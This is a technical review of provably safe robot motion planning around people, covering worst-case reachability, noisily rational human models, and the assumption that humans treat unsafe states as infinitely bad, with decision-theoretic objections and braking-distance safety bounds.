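# Safe robot planning around people when all that is assumed is that they avoid unsafe states

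## The planning problem and the usual models of the person

Safe robot planning around people means choosing a robot's movements so that it does not hit anyone. The robot may be a self-driving car turning left across oncoming traffic, or a small drone crossing a room where somebody is walking. The designer controls the robot but not the person, who has aims that no sensor detects and may or may not react to what the robot does. Any proof of safety therefore rests on some assumption about that person, and much of the research consists of trying different assumptions.

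### States, turns and the safe set

Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, set the problem up with robot and person acting in alternation. One list of numbers $x$, the joint state, describes both of them. The robot takes an action $u_R$, which changes the state to

$$x' = f_R(x, u_R),$$

and then the person takes an action $u_H$, which changes it to

$$x = f_H(x', u_H),$$

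after which the robot acts again. The functions $f_R$ and $f_H$ are the dynamics: they hold the physics of how each party moves. Real drivers do not wait their turn, of course, but if each step is short enough the difference hardly matters.

In a simple example, the robot drives one car and a person drives another. The joint state has eight numbers, because each car has two position coordinates, a speed $v$ and a heading $\theta$. An action is a steering angle and an acceleration, both within limits. Over a time step of length $\tau$, a car's position shifts by $v\cos\theta\,\tau$ along one axis and $v\sin\theta\,\tau$ along the other, while the action changes its speed and heading. Each action affects only the four numbers for the car it controls.

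The safe set $\mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}}$ contains the joint states that count as safe. For the two cars it can be every state in which they are at least some distance $d_{\text{safe}}$ apart:

$$\mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}} = \{x : \lVert (x_R, y_R) - (x_H, y_H) \rVert \ge d_{\text{safe}}\}.$$

A trajectory is the whole sequence of states, including the intermediate ones after the robot has moved and before the person has. It is safe if it never leaves the safe set, so a single violation makes the whole trajectory unsafe, however late it occurs. This definition does not require the robot to make progress. A robot car that never leaves its parking space can satisfy it, provided nobody drives into the car. So a planner needs a second score, usually the time the robot takes to reach its goal.

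### What the person wants

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The robot's policy $\pi_R$, the person's policy $\pi_H$ and a starting state together determine exactly one trajectory, which is easy to check for safety. However, the designer does not know $\pi_H$.

One way to model a person is through what she wants. A human reward function $r_H$ assigns a number to each step, higher for steps she likes better. Under this model, she chooses actions that make the total large, usually with later steps counting for somewhat less. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, use a simple reward function for a person crossing a room, in which the reward of each step is minus the distance walked and the walk has to end at a goal $g$. Someone who maximises that reward walks straight to $g$. A driver's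 reward function would have to weigh progress, comfort, the risk of a fine and much else, with weights that differ between drivers and probably change over time for the same driver.

The robot could infer the reward function by watching the person only if it already had a theory of how rewards lead to behaviour. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example on a grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. A short-sighted person, who looks no more than four steps ahead, heads for the bottom because she sees only that reward. An observer who assumes she is far-sighted but slightly erratic must conclude that the bottom reward is not much smaller than the top one, which may be quite wrong. In the same experiments, when the observer knew the person's kind of irrationality, the accuracy of the inferred rewards varied from one kind to another. Using the wrong theory of the person's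 decisions reduced accuracy by far more than that variation.

### A guarantee covers a class of people

Since the designer does not know $\pi_H$, a safety guarantee has to cover a chosen class $\Pi$ of possible human policies. The robot's policy is safe for $\Pi$ if the trajectory is safe for every $\pi_H$ in $\Pi$ and every permitted starting state.

Enlarging $\Pi$ makes the claim stronger, because it covers more people, but also harder to establish. A robot policy that is safe for the larger class is also safe for the smaller one, but the reverse need not hold, so enlarging $\Pi$ can rule out robot policies but never add acceptable ones. The remaining policies tend to keep the robot farther from people.

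The smallest useful class of human behaviors contains only one. In *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2019) simulated a robot car that planned as if the human-driven car beside it would hold its current heading and speed, updating that forecast at every control step. The human-driven car then curved into the robot's lane, and the two collided. Updating the forecast did not help, because by the time it had changed enough to affect the robot's plan, the robot was already in a position where a human driver could make a crash unavoidable.

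### The worst-case model

At the other extreme, the worst-case human model allows the person to take any physically possible action, including trying to collide with the robot. The basic tool for reasoning about this model is the reachable set, which contains every state a system could be in after a given time, under any action the model allows.

The obvious approach is to compute the person's reachable set forwards in time and keep the robot out of it. A pedestrian who can walk at 1 metre per second in any direction could be anywhere within a disc of radius 1 metre after one second, and of radius 5 metres after five, which is 25 times the area. In a corridor, the set soon leaves the robot no space to plan a path through. Leung and colleagues attribute this excess caution to the way the forward calculation treats the robot, as if it had to commit to a whole path now and could not react later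 to where the person actually goes.

Backward reachability repairs this. The calculation starts from the collision states and works back in time, marking every state from which the person could force a collision even though the robot responds as well as it can. In the version of Leung and colleagues, which runs in continuous time, $x_{\text{rel}}$ is the state of one car relative to the other, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of collisions, and $t$ is negative because it counts back from the end of the horizon. The states to avoid are

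$$\mathcal{A}(t) = \{\bar{x} : \exists u_H(\cdot)\ \forall u_R(\cdot)\ \exists s \in [t,0],\ x_{\text{rel}}(t)=\bar{x} \text{ and } x_{\text{rel}}(s) \in \mathcal{T}\}.$$

A starting point $\bar{x}$ belongs to the set if the person can drive in a way that leads to a collision within the horizon no matter how the robot drives. A robot travelling fast just behind a person's slower car is in this set, because the person might brake hard. A robot alongside the person's car often is not, because it can swerve if the person does.

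To find the set, they solve an equation (the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, which describes games between two opposed players in continuous time) for a value function $V$. At the end of the game $V$ is the gap between the outlines of the two cars, negative if they overlap. Working backwards gives the gap that best play on both sides leads to, so that a value of −0.3 means 30 centimetres of overlap if the person does her worst and the robot its best. The states to avoid are those with $V \le 0$. The robot's best evasive action is then

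$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} \min_{u_H} \nabla V(x_{\text{rel}})^{T} f_{\text{rel}}(x_{\text{rel}}, u_R, u_H),$$

the one that raises $V$ fastest against the most hostile reply, with $f_{\text{rel}}$ the dynamics of the relative state. The heavy computing happens in advance, and on the road the robot only looks values up.

That is about as strong a guarantee as anyone could ask for. It has three costs.

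One difficulty is computing time. The relative state of the two cars had seven dimensions, and even a coarse grid had about ten million points and took about 70 hours to compute. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2018) had reported 16 hours for a grid of the same size on another processor, so the time depends a good deal on the set-up. The main obstacle is that, at nine grid points per dimension, each added dimension makes the table nine times larger. This limits how realistic the physics can be. In tests with a full-size car, $V$ fell below zero in spite of the theory. Leung and colleagues attributed this to the robot car's steering, which needs about two seconds to go from one extreme to the other. The guarantee covered every human driver, but it assumed that the robot car could make that steering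 change instantly.

A guarantee without a time limit also requires that the person's car cannot outdrive the robot's. Otherwise an adversary who starts far away can still catch up, and the set of states to avoid may grow without bound. Many useful robots don't meet this condition. For example, the drone used by Fisac and colleagues plans at no more than 0.25 metres per second in each direction, in a room less than 4 metres wide, with a person who walks at about 1 metre per second. No planner could prevent a collision if the person tried to walk into the drone.

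A buffer can also make the robot too cautious. Leung and colleagues had two cars start side by side and swap lanes within a short stretch of road, as cars do where traffic joins and leaves a motorway. When the cars were side by side, $V$ was about 0.5, and it could fall to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second. A buffer that made the robot take protective action whenever $V$ was 0.5 or less might have given the steering time to catch up. But it would have been active from the start, so the robot could not have changed lanes, even next to a driver just as keen to avoid a crash. Even with a buffer of only 0.05, the robot swerved in response to a simulated human car that stayed in its own lane, slightly off centre.

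In crowds, this excess caution is called the freezing robot problem. Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024), in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, quote the original 2010 definition, which says that once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner decides that "all forward paths are unsafe", and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. *Frozone* (2020) describes the problem as a situation in which every velocity the robot could choose might lead to a collision. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) argues that better forecasts of each pedestrian won't solve the problem if the planner has no model of cooperation. People in a crowd make room for one another, and a planner that ignores this treats the way as blocked when a pedestrian would expect a gap to open.

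The problem also arises in less dense crowds. Sun and colleagues cite experiments in which performance was three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, though robots came to a complete stop only at 0.55. They also work through an example of a doorway wide enough for two, where a robot detours to avoid a person because it expects her to walk straight through without giving way. Most of this evidence concerns planners that ignore the person's willingness to make room. The worst-case human model also allows her to close the gap on purpose, so a planner that uses it is unlikely to do better.

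Researchers still use the adversarial model. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) uses a neural network to approximate the value function for a car avoiding a hostile human agent. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework* (2026) uses the same kind of pursuit game to rule out positions near a walking person for an indoor robot, but acknowledges that the adversarial assumption can make the robot overly conservative in practice.

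### The noisily rational model

The main alternative gives the person a purpose. In the noisily rational model she chooses better-valued actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) traces the idea to work by Luce in 1959 and by Ziebart and colleagues in 2010, and calls it the most common way of allowing for random departures from the best choice. Fisac and colleagues write it as

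$$P(u_H \mid x_H; \beta, \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_H(x_H, u_H; \theta)}}{\sum_{\tilde{u}} e^{\beta Q_H(x_H, \tilde{u}; \theta)}}.$$

Here $x_H$ is the person's own state, and $\theta$ (no longer a heading) stands for the parameters of her reward function, such as the place she is walking to. $Q_H$ is the total reward she can expect if she takes action $u_H$ now and acts as well as possible afterwards. For the walker, $Q_H$ is minus the sum of the step's length and the distance then left to the goal. The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly she favors the best action. At $\beta = 0$ she picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, the probability that she picks the best action approaches 1.

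Suppose one step leads straight to the goal and another adds a metre to the walk. With $\beta = 0.05$, the person is only about 5 per cent less likely to take the detour than the direct step, but with $\beta = 10$ she is about 22,000 times less likely to. Applying the formula repeatedly gives a forecast of where she may be at each later moment. The robot can then plan around the likely places and use the rest of the room.

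However large $\beta$ is, every action has a probability above zero. A robot that had to avoid everything the model permits would again be using the worst-case human model, so the designer has to choose an acceptable risk. Fisac and colleagues set it at a 1 per cent probability of collision. The guarantee that collisions are rare then depends on people acting with the probabilities in the model, so the designer needs the right reward function and a suitable $\beta$.

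They tested what happens otherwise by recording people walking and replaying the walks to a simulated drone. In one set-up, the floor had a coffee spill that the drone's model did not include, and the 16 walkers stepped around it. With $\beta$ fixed at 10, the drone went on predicting the straight path, kept to its course and came dangerously close to them. With $\beta$ fixed at 0.05, the drone also came closer than one that re-estimated $\beta$ as it went along. The walkers were behaving rationally, and a model that included the spill would have predicted them well, but a designer cannot list every such obstacle in advance.

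People also depart from the formula systematically. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020) studies choices under risk, where people often prefer a safer option with a lower average reward. It finds that a robot that allowed for this got in its partners' way less than one using the noisily rational model. Changing $\beta$ cannot capture this preference, because it only changes how widely the probability is spread around the action with the highest value. If people reliably prefer a different action, the forecast is centred on the wrong one.

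A designer can assume that a person might do anything, or specify the person's goals in full, but many assumptions lie between these extremes. The question is how little the designer can assume about the person and still guarantee safety. Most drivers would rather not crash, however much they differ in other ways. Inala and colleagues start from roughly this assumption, treating unsafe states as infinitely bad for the person and leaving the rest of her reward function open.

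## Assuming only that the person avoids unsafe states

Predicting what the person will do would require knowing what she wants, which actions she considers, and which robot actions she takes into account. The robot has none of this information, so Inala and colleagues make one assumption about each of the three and leave everything else open. The assumptions refer to a model of how she decides, which is described first.

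### How the person chooses

Suppose the robot has just moved and the joint state is $x'_0$. The person now compares plans, where a plan $\vec{u}_H = (u_{H,0}, u_{H,1}, \dots)$ is an infinite sequence of her own actions, each from the set $\mathcal{U}_H$ of actions available to her. She doesn't know what the robot will do between her actions, but she assumes that each of its later actions will come from a set $\hat{\mathcal{U}}_R$ of anticipated robot actions.

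A plan and a sequence of robot actions $\vec{u}_R$ together fix a trajectory $x'_0, x_0, x'_1, x_1, \dots$ and therefore a total reward. The value of the plan is the lowest total that any anticipated sequence of robot actions could bring about:

$$J_H(x'_0, \vec{u}_H) = \min_{\vec{u}_R \in \hat{\mathcal{U}}_R^\infty} \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_H(x'_t, u_{H,t}, x_t).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later steps count for less. From the set $\mathcal{U}_H^\infty$ of all her plans, the person picks a plan $\vec{u}_H^*$ with the highest value, so that

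$$J_H(x'_0, \vec{u}_H^*) \ge J_H(x'_0, \vec{u}_H) \quad \text{for every other plan } \vec{u}_H,$$

and takes its first action. Once the robot has moved again, she chooses afresh. The rule's usual name is maximin, because she maximises a minimum.

The person's choice depends heavily on which robot actions she anticipates. Suppose going first at a junction is worth 8 to her if the robot slows down and 2 if it keeps its speed, while waiting is worth 4 either way. If she anticipates both actions, she values going first at its worst case, 2, so she waits. If she doesn't consider that the robot might keep its speed, she values going first at 8, so she goes.

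The formula also makes her more cautious than necessary, because a plan is a fixed sequence that cannot depend on what the robot does later. Suppose she meets the robot in a corridor just wide enough for both, has no room to retreat, and anticipates that it may pass on either side. Any fixed plan puts her on the left or the right when they meet, and some anticipated robot action puts the robot there too. A real person would wait to see which side the robot took and then use the other. The modeled person also re-plans at every step, but she evaluates each plan as if she could not.

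### The three assumptions

Assumption III.1 concerns her reward function:

$$r_H(x', u_H, x) = -\infty \quad \text{if } x' \notin \mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}} \text{ or } x \notin \mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}}.$$

In words, she treats any step that starts or ends in an unsafe state as infinitely bad. Everything else about $r_H$ is open.

Assumption III.2 concerns what she anticipates. The designer names one robot backup action $u_R^0$, such as gradual braking, and assumes that

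$$u_R^0 \in \hat{\mathcal{U}}_R.$$

So the person always allows that the robot may take this one cautious action. She may also allow for many other actions, and the designer doesn't need to know what they are.

Assumption III.3 concerns her own evasive actions. The designer names a human backup action set $\mathcal{U}_H^0 \subseteq \mathcal{U}_H$ and assumes that

$$\text{if } \max_{\vec{u}_H \in \mathcal{U}_H^\infty} J_H(x', \vec{u}_H) = -\infty, \quad \text{then } \pi_H(x') \in \mathcal{U}_H^0.$$

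If none of the person's plans guarantees safety, she takes some action from the set. For a driver, the set might contain every action that slows the car at a certain rate or faster, whatever the steering. The designer does not have to guess which action she will choose.

A driver can satisfy all three assumptions and still enjoy cutting in, never yield out of courtesy, or want to hold the robot up for an hour, so long as she will not crash to get her way. She can even accelerate towards the robot, provided she still has a plan that keeps her safe against everything she anticipates. The assumptions exclude anyone who wants a collision or would accept one for a large enough reward.

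Assumption III.1 has "if" where an earlier draft, *Safe Human-Interactive Control Modulo Fault* by Inala, Ma and colleagues, has "if and only if". The earlier wording makes unsafe states the only things the person regards as infinitely bad. The plain "if" is weaker and allows her to have other absolute prohibitions. She might refuse ever to mount the pavement, for example, even where that is the only way to avoid a crash. Any plan she values above minus infinity is still safe against every robot action she anticipates, and if her prohibitions leave her without such a plan, Assumption III.3 applies.

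### What minus infinity does to the sum

The discount factor is positive, so $\gamma^t$ times minus infinity is minus infinity for every $t$. If the other rewards are bounded, one unsafe step anywhere in the trajectory therefore makes the whole sum minus infinity. A plan's value is the minimum over all anticipated robot behaviour, so it is minus infinity if any anticipated sequence leads to an unsafe state.

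A plan is acceptable if its value is above minus infinity, which means that it keeps both parties in the safe set for every robot action the person anticipates. All other plans are unacceptable. If any acceptable plan exists, a person who maximises $J_H$ chooses one.

Comfort, hurry, fuel and fines affect which acceptable plan the person chooses, but a safety argument must hold for every acceptable plan. If her reward is 0 at every safe step, for example, all her acceptable plans tie at 0, and the maximin rule lets her pick any of them. A robot that is safe for every permitted reward function must therefore be safe for whichever plan she picks.

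The same example shows that assuming optimal choice adds little. Inala and colleagues make this assumption for simplicity. Their earlier draft calls it strong, and Remark III.5 in the later version also drops it. The person only needs to choose a plan with a value above minus infinity. A driver who takes a poor route, brakes too early and misjudges how long everything will take still meets this requirement if none of this leads to a crash. By the same remark, she may choose at random, with probability proportional to $\exp(J_H)$, which is the noisily rational model applied to whole plans.

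The next step uses Assumption III.2. Suppose the person has an acceptable plan and takes its first action, and the robot then takes its backup action. The rest of her plan is still acceptable, because she had already checked the plan against every sequence of anticipated robot actions, including those that begin with the backup action. She may prefer to switch to another plan, but since an acceptable one exists, she will only switch to one that is also acceptable. Inala and colleagues repeat this argument to prove a lemma that she always has an acceptable plan as long as the robot keeps taking its backup action. If the robot does something she did not anticipate, the argument fails at that step.

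The lemma also needs the person to look far enough ahead. Her plans run on forever, and the sum has infinitely many terms, so the model assumes quite a lot about her foresight even though it assumes very little about what she wants. A driver at 30 metres per second who can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop. Suppose a stationary robot is 65 metres in front of her and she looks only two seconds ahead. She will find nothing wrong with holding her speed, because she covers only 60 metres in that time, but it is already too late to avoid a crash by braking, however much she wants to.

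### Why a large finite penalty is weaker

A very large but finite penalty for a crash would seem more natural, since people give risks finite weight and the designer could simply choose a large number.

Consider a noisily rational person with two plans and $\beta = 1$. The safe plan is worth 0. The unsafe plan gains her 5, perhaps by saving time, minus a penalty of 10, so it is worth −5. The probability that she takes the unsafe plan is

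$$\frac{e^{-5}}{e^{0} + e^{-5}} \approx 0.0067,$$

or 0.67 per cent. That is some 7 times in 1,000 encounters, which would be a terrible record for a car. If the penalty is infinite, the numerator is $e^{-\infty} = 0$ and the probability is exactly zero.

Raising the penalty shrinks the number quickly, but how high is high enough depends on what the unsafe plan gains her, which the robot doesn't know:

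| Penalty for the unsafe plan | Probability she takes it if it gains her 5 | Probability she takes it if it gains her 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67% | 99.995% |
| 26 | about 1 in 1.3 billion | 0.25% |
| infinite | 0 | 0 |

A penalty of 26 looks ample for the first person. For somebody in more of a hurry it fails once in about 400 encounters.

The number of unsafe plans matters as well. If the first person has a hundred unsafe plans worth −5 each and one safe plan worth 0, each unsafe plan is unlikely, but together they have a probability of about 40 per cent. Such an imbalance is plausible, since a driver has countless ways to hit another car and perhaps only a few ways to avoid it. With an infinite penalty, every unsafe plan has a weight of zero, so their total probability is zero however many there are.

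Discounting weakens a finite penalty further. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty of 1,000 that falls fifty steps ahead counts for about 5 now.

Some of this trouble comes from the noise, because a person who always takes the best plan would avoid the crash under any penalty larger than the gain. But the designer would still have to know an upper limit on the gain, which requires knowing something about the rest of her reward function. The infinite penalty removes that need, which is a good reason to use it in a proof, but it is not evidence that anyone's aversion to crashing is infinite.

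### When every plan is unacceptable

Sometimes no plan is acceptable. Every plan then has a value of minus infinity, so they all tie for the maximum and the maximin rule permits any of them. In the random version, every plan has a weight of zero, so the formula divides zero by zero.

Most real people would still much rather scrape a bumper than crash head-on, but under Assumption III.1 both outcomes have a value of minus infinity. A plan that fails against one anticipated robot action in a hundred also has the same value as a plan that fails against all of them. So when a driver sees no way to be certain of safety, accelerating has the same value as braking under this objective.

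This can happen even when no collision is imminent. Suppose the person is following the robot's car at 20 metres per second, about 70 kilometres per hour, with a gap of 5 metres and no room to swerve. She can brake at up to 6 metres per second squared, which stops her in 33.3 metres if we ignore her reaction time.

Braking gradually, at 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 100 metres to stop. If she anticipates only this, she can match its speed all the way down, so she has acceptable plans. If she also anticipates an emergency stop at 8 metres per second squared, the robot would stop in 25 metres, and she would need a gap of at least 8.3 metres to stop behind it. Her gap is only 5 metres, so every plan of hers is now worth minus infinity, although only what she anticipates has changed. If she allows for braking at 10 metres per second squared, she needs a gap of 13.3 metres.

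Adding an action to $\hat{\mathcal{U}}_R$ means taking the minimum over more sequences, so no plan's value can rise and some may fall to minus infinity. A person who anticipates more robot actions therefore has fewer acceptable plans, or at best the same ones, and runs out of them in more situations. The designer must assume that she anticipates at least $u_R^0$, and a person who anticipates only that action has the most acceptable plans. Oddly, the maximin rule most often fails to restrict the behaviour of the driver who worries most about what the robot may do.

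Assumption III.3 covers these states. In the example, let the human backup action set contain every action that brakes at 3 metres per second squared or harder. The person has no acceptable plan, so under the assumption she takes one of these actions. If she fears an emergency stop but the robot brakes only gradually, at 2 metres per second squared, she stops within 67 metres while the robot needs 100, so the gap never closes.

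The draft had a weaker assumption at this point. There, $\mathcal{U}_H$ stands for the actions that the person considers, and Inala and colleagues assume only that the backup set and this set have an action in common:

$$\mathcal{U}_H^0 \cap \mathcal{U}_H \neq \emptyset.$$

The person considers at least one evasive action but does not have to take it. This is enough if the action is part of an acceptable plan, because the maximum is then above minus infinity and she will choose that plan or another acceptable one. In the example, this is enough for the driver who anticipates only gradual braking.

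It does not work for the driver who also anticipates an emergency stop. She considers braking, as the draft requires, but she values it at minus infinity, like every other action. The draft's assumptions therefore allow her to accelerate into the back of a gently slowing robot, which Assumption III.3 rules out.

Whereas Assumption III.1 concerns what the person wants, the stronger Assumption III.3 concerns what she does when she believes no action is certain to keep her safe. A person who wants to avoid a crash will not necessarily brake; she might freeze or swerve into the next lane. The designer can make the assumption more likely to hold by enlarging $\mathcal{U}_H^0$, and it is trivially true if the set contains every action she could take. But the robot must then be ready for anything she might do in such a state, which brings back the worst-case human model where it is most restrictive.

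### People who accept small risks

The obvious objection is that people do crash and take chances. In the draft, Inala and colleagues concede that real accidents contradict the assumption of an infinitely bad reward, and give two ways an accident can happen. Either the driver had a safe sequence of actions and failed to take it, perhaps because she did not see the other car, or the other driver did something she did not anticipate, such as cutting in front of her.

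Neither of these involves a driver who decided that saving a minute was worth a crash. Someone who pulls out in front of a motorcycle she has not seen may be as averse to collisions as the model requires, but she is mistaken about where the motorcycle is. Accidents of this kind are therefore evidence against the model as a whole, which assumes that she knows the state and acts on it, more than against its assumption about her reward. The guarantee still depends on what people do, so it does not cover a driver who does not look, whatever she would have preferred.

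The harder case is the person who knowingly takes the risk. Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, weights each outcome's value by its probability and includes an axiom called continuity. Stefánsson's *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* states the axiom for any three outcomes where $A$ is better than $B$ and $B$ is better than $C$. There must be some probability $p$, strictly between 0 and 1, such that a rational person is indifferent between getting $B$ for certain and a gamble that gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise.

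Suppose arriving a minute early ($A$) is worth 1, arriving on time ($B$) is worth 0, and a crash ($C$) is worth −1,000,000. The person will then accept up to about a one-in-a-million chance of a crash to save the minute. If a crash is instead worth minus infinity, a gamble that gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise is worth minus infinity for every $p$ below 1, so she will refuse it however small the chance of a crash.

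People do take small risks of death for small gains. Stefánsson gives the example of someone who crosses back over a road to fetch a dropped £5 note, which slightly raises her chance of being killed by a car. This counts against the common intuition that some outcomes are too bad to risk for a trifle. Stefánsson doesn't think the example settles whether refusing all such gambles could be rational, and adds that people may not even think of the catastrophe when they take the risk. But a robot designer has little use for the question of rationality, because the design depends on what people do.

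An infinite penalty also makes all options that risk incurring it equally bad, however small the risk. Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, describes a doctor who must choose between three medicines for a patient who will die untreated. All three cure the disease, but they may also cause a fatal reaction, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001 respectively. The third is plainly the right choice. But if death has infinite disutility, any positive probability of it makes the expected utility minus infinity, so the three medicines rank equally. A driver who reasoned this way would see no difference between a careful journey and a reckless one, because both carry some chance of a crash.

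One can reply on behalf of Inala and colleagues that their person ranks plans by the worst case over a set of robot actions, $\hat{\mathcal{U}}_R$, rather than by expected utility. The formula for $J_H$ contains no probabilities that could multiply the minus infinity. A crash that could follow only from a robot action outside that set does not affect the value of her plan. So she can cross a road in front of a stopped robot, as long as she does not anticipate that it will suddenly drive off.

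This removes the multiplication problem, but maximin itself has a bad reputation. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi, 1975) attacks it as a rule for rational choice, in reply to the philosopher John Rawls, who had based a theory of justice on it. Harsanyi imagines someone in New York with two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of flying is death, so a maximin chooser must take the bad job, however unlikely a plane accident is. For the same reason, such a person could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

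Harsanyi's examples all let the worst case include anything that could conceivably happen. If Smith's doctor reasons that way, the three medicines tie again, this time without any probabilities, because the worst case for each is that the patient dies. The person in the model avoids this paralysis because she leaves most conceivable robot actions out of $\hat{\mathcal{U}}_R$. The set plays the same role as a probability threshold in some versions of decision theory. Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, describes theories that separate the possibilities a person must consider from those so remote that she may ignore them. The cut-off is usually a probability, but in Smith's own theory it depends on how abnormal the outcome would be, which is probably closer to how drivers think. Few people plan around a car swerving across the centre line for no reason, which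 is abnormal in a way that slowing down in traffic is not.

If $\hat{\mathcal{U}}_R$ were completely open, this reply would make the assumption impossible to refute, because whenever someone took a chance on what the robot would do, a defender could say that she did not really anticipate the action that would have hurt her. Assumption III.2 limits this defense by requiring the set to include the robot's backup action, $u_R^0$. A driver who gambles that the robot won't make an emergency stop can still satisfy the assumptions, but she violates them if she follows so closely that she would hit the robot if it braked gradually, even though she could drop back. The objection from accepted risk therefore depends on how often people gamble on the robot not taking its backup action, rather than on whether they ever take risks. This is a fairly narrow empirical question that crash records and experiments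 with drivers can help answer.

A person may also accept risks that are unrelated to the robot's choices, such as taking a wet bend too fast and trusting her tyres to grip. The dynamics $f_H$ give exactly one next state for each of her actions, so the model can't represent the chance that the tyres slip, and it fits her only if they grip.

A lexicographic preference can partly replace minus infinity. Someone with such a preference compares options on the more important matter first and uses the less important one only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by first letter and then by second. If Smith's doctor compares the probability of death first, he chooses the third medicine, as he should. But someone with this preference would also give up any amount of comfort or time for the tiniest reduction in that probability, so she would not cross the road for the £5 note. Huemer (2010),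 in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues more generally that theories with this structure may become irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical once risk is involved.

*Filtered Maximization*, which Barrington (2022) proposes in *Deontological decision theory*, is closer to the structure that Inala and colleagues use. It models a moral absolutist who thinks that good consequences can justify a small risk of violating a duty but not a large one. It gives outcomes a separate "duty value" and uses it to filter out some acts. Assumption III.1 is also a filter, since it removes the unacceptable plans and leaves the rest of the reward to decide among the others. It is cruder, because a plan passes or fails on its worst anticipated case, however unlikely that case is. This suits a designer who does not know how the person estimates risks. A richer ranking could also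 include the person's preferences among unacceptable plans, and might make Assumption III.3 unnecessary, but the designer would have to know how she compares one crash with another.

Harsanyi grants that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, when it recommends much the same thing as expected utility. That much agreement is enough for the robot's purposes. The person may weigh probabilities and treat a crash as only finitely bad, provided that she does not pick an unacceptable plan when she has an acceptable one and that she takes an evasive action when she has none. In ordinary traffic, where dropping back a few metres delays her by a second or two, she will mostly make the same choice whether she treats a crash as infinitely bad or only very bad. The choices differ when staying safe means giving up a lot, as when nobody in a long queue will let her in and the only gap is tight.

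They also differ if the designer draws the edge of the safe set in a place that means nothing to the person. Stefánsson shows that when outcomes shade into each other, it is difficult to treat one as so bad that no benefit justifies any risk of it. Suppose outcomes are ranked from worst to best in small steps, and two assumptions hold. The first is that, instead of any outcome for certain, a person would accept some gamble between the one just above it and the one just below. The second is that whenever she accepts some chance of a bad outcome, she would accept a smaller chance of the next one down. Applying the second assumption repeatedly leads to the bottom of the list, so she ends up accepting some chance of the worst outcome in return for a tiny improvement. Stefánsson blocks the argument with a threshold below which outcomes count as catastrophic and the person stops making these trade-offs.

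For two cars, contact is a natural threshold, because a collision is a different sort of event from a clearance of 1 centimetre, even though the distances hardly differ. A careful designer might instead set $d_{\text{safe}}$ so that every state with less than 2 metres between the vehicles counts as unsafe. Assumption III.1 then requires the person to regard a clearance of 1.9 metres as infinitely bad, though many drivers would readily pass at that distance. Widening the margin for caution therefore strengthens the assumption about the person and shrinks the class of people whom the guarantee covers. In their simulations, Inala and colleagues treat robot and person as rectangles and count a state as unsafe only if the two overlap, a threshold on which nearly every driver would agree.

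## Assumptions drawn from braking ability, traffic rules and law

A designer can also assume limits on a person's behaviour directly, without modelling what the person wants. These limits can come from physics (how fast the person moves and how quickly they can stop), the care that road users owe one another, or traffic law. Researchers have based safety proofs on all three. The proofs show only that certain collisions won't happen or won't be the robot's fault, so the robot could still be in a collision.

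### Limits on speed and braking

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, treat the person as an obstacle that moves continuously and never faster than a known speed $V$. Within that limit the person can do anything, including turning on the spot and rushing at the robot. A slow robot cannot be guaranteed to stay clear of such a person, so they require only passive safety, a notion from Maček and colleagues (2009). Passive safety allows a collision only when the robot is at rest.

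The robot may brake at any time. Before it accelerates or chooses a new curve, its distance $d$ from the person must satisfy

$$d > \frac{v^2}{2b} + V\,\frac{v}{b} + \left(\frac{A}{b}+1\right)\left(\frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon\,(v+V)\right),$$

where $v$ is the robot's speed, $b$ its braking rate, $A$ its greatest acceleration and $\varepsilon$ the longest time between two of its decisions. The first term is the robot's stopping distance. Stopping takes $v/b$ seconds, and the second term is how far the person can come towards the robot in that time. The last term covers the delay. For up to $\varepsilon$ seconds the robot may go on accelerating before it can decide to brake, and it then has extra speed to lose while the person keeps coming.

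For a robot and a person who both move at 1 metre per second, with $A$ and $b$ at 1 metre per second squared and $\varepsilon$ at 0.05 seconds, the formula gives 1.70 metres. If the obstacle could not move, 0.60 metres would be enough.

Mitsch and colleagues used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion, to prove that a robot stays passively safe if it starts at rest and obeys this condition. The proof leaves all the quantities as symbols, so it holds whatever their values. The designer has to supply the robot's own figures, but $V$ is the only figure needed for the person.

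A robot must travel more slowly if it allows for obstacles moving towards it. With the same acceleration, braking and delay, a robot in a corridor with 1.25 metres to the nearest obstacle can travel at 1.48 metres per second if the obstacle is stationary, but only at 0.77 if the obstacle may approach at 1 metre per second. When the distance is 0.25 metres, as in a doorway, these speeds fall to 0.61 and about 0.12 metres per second.

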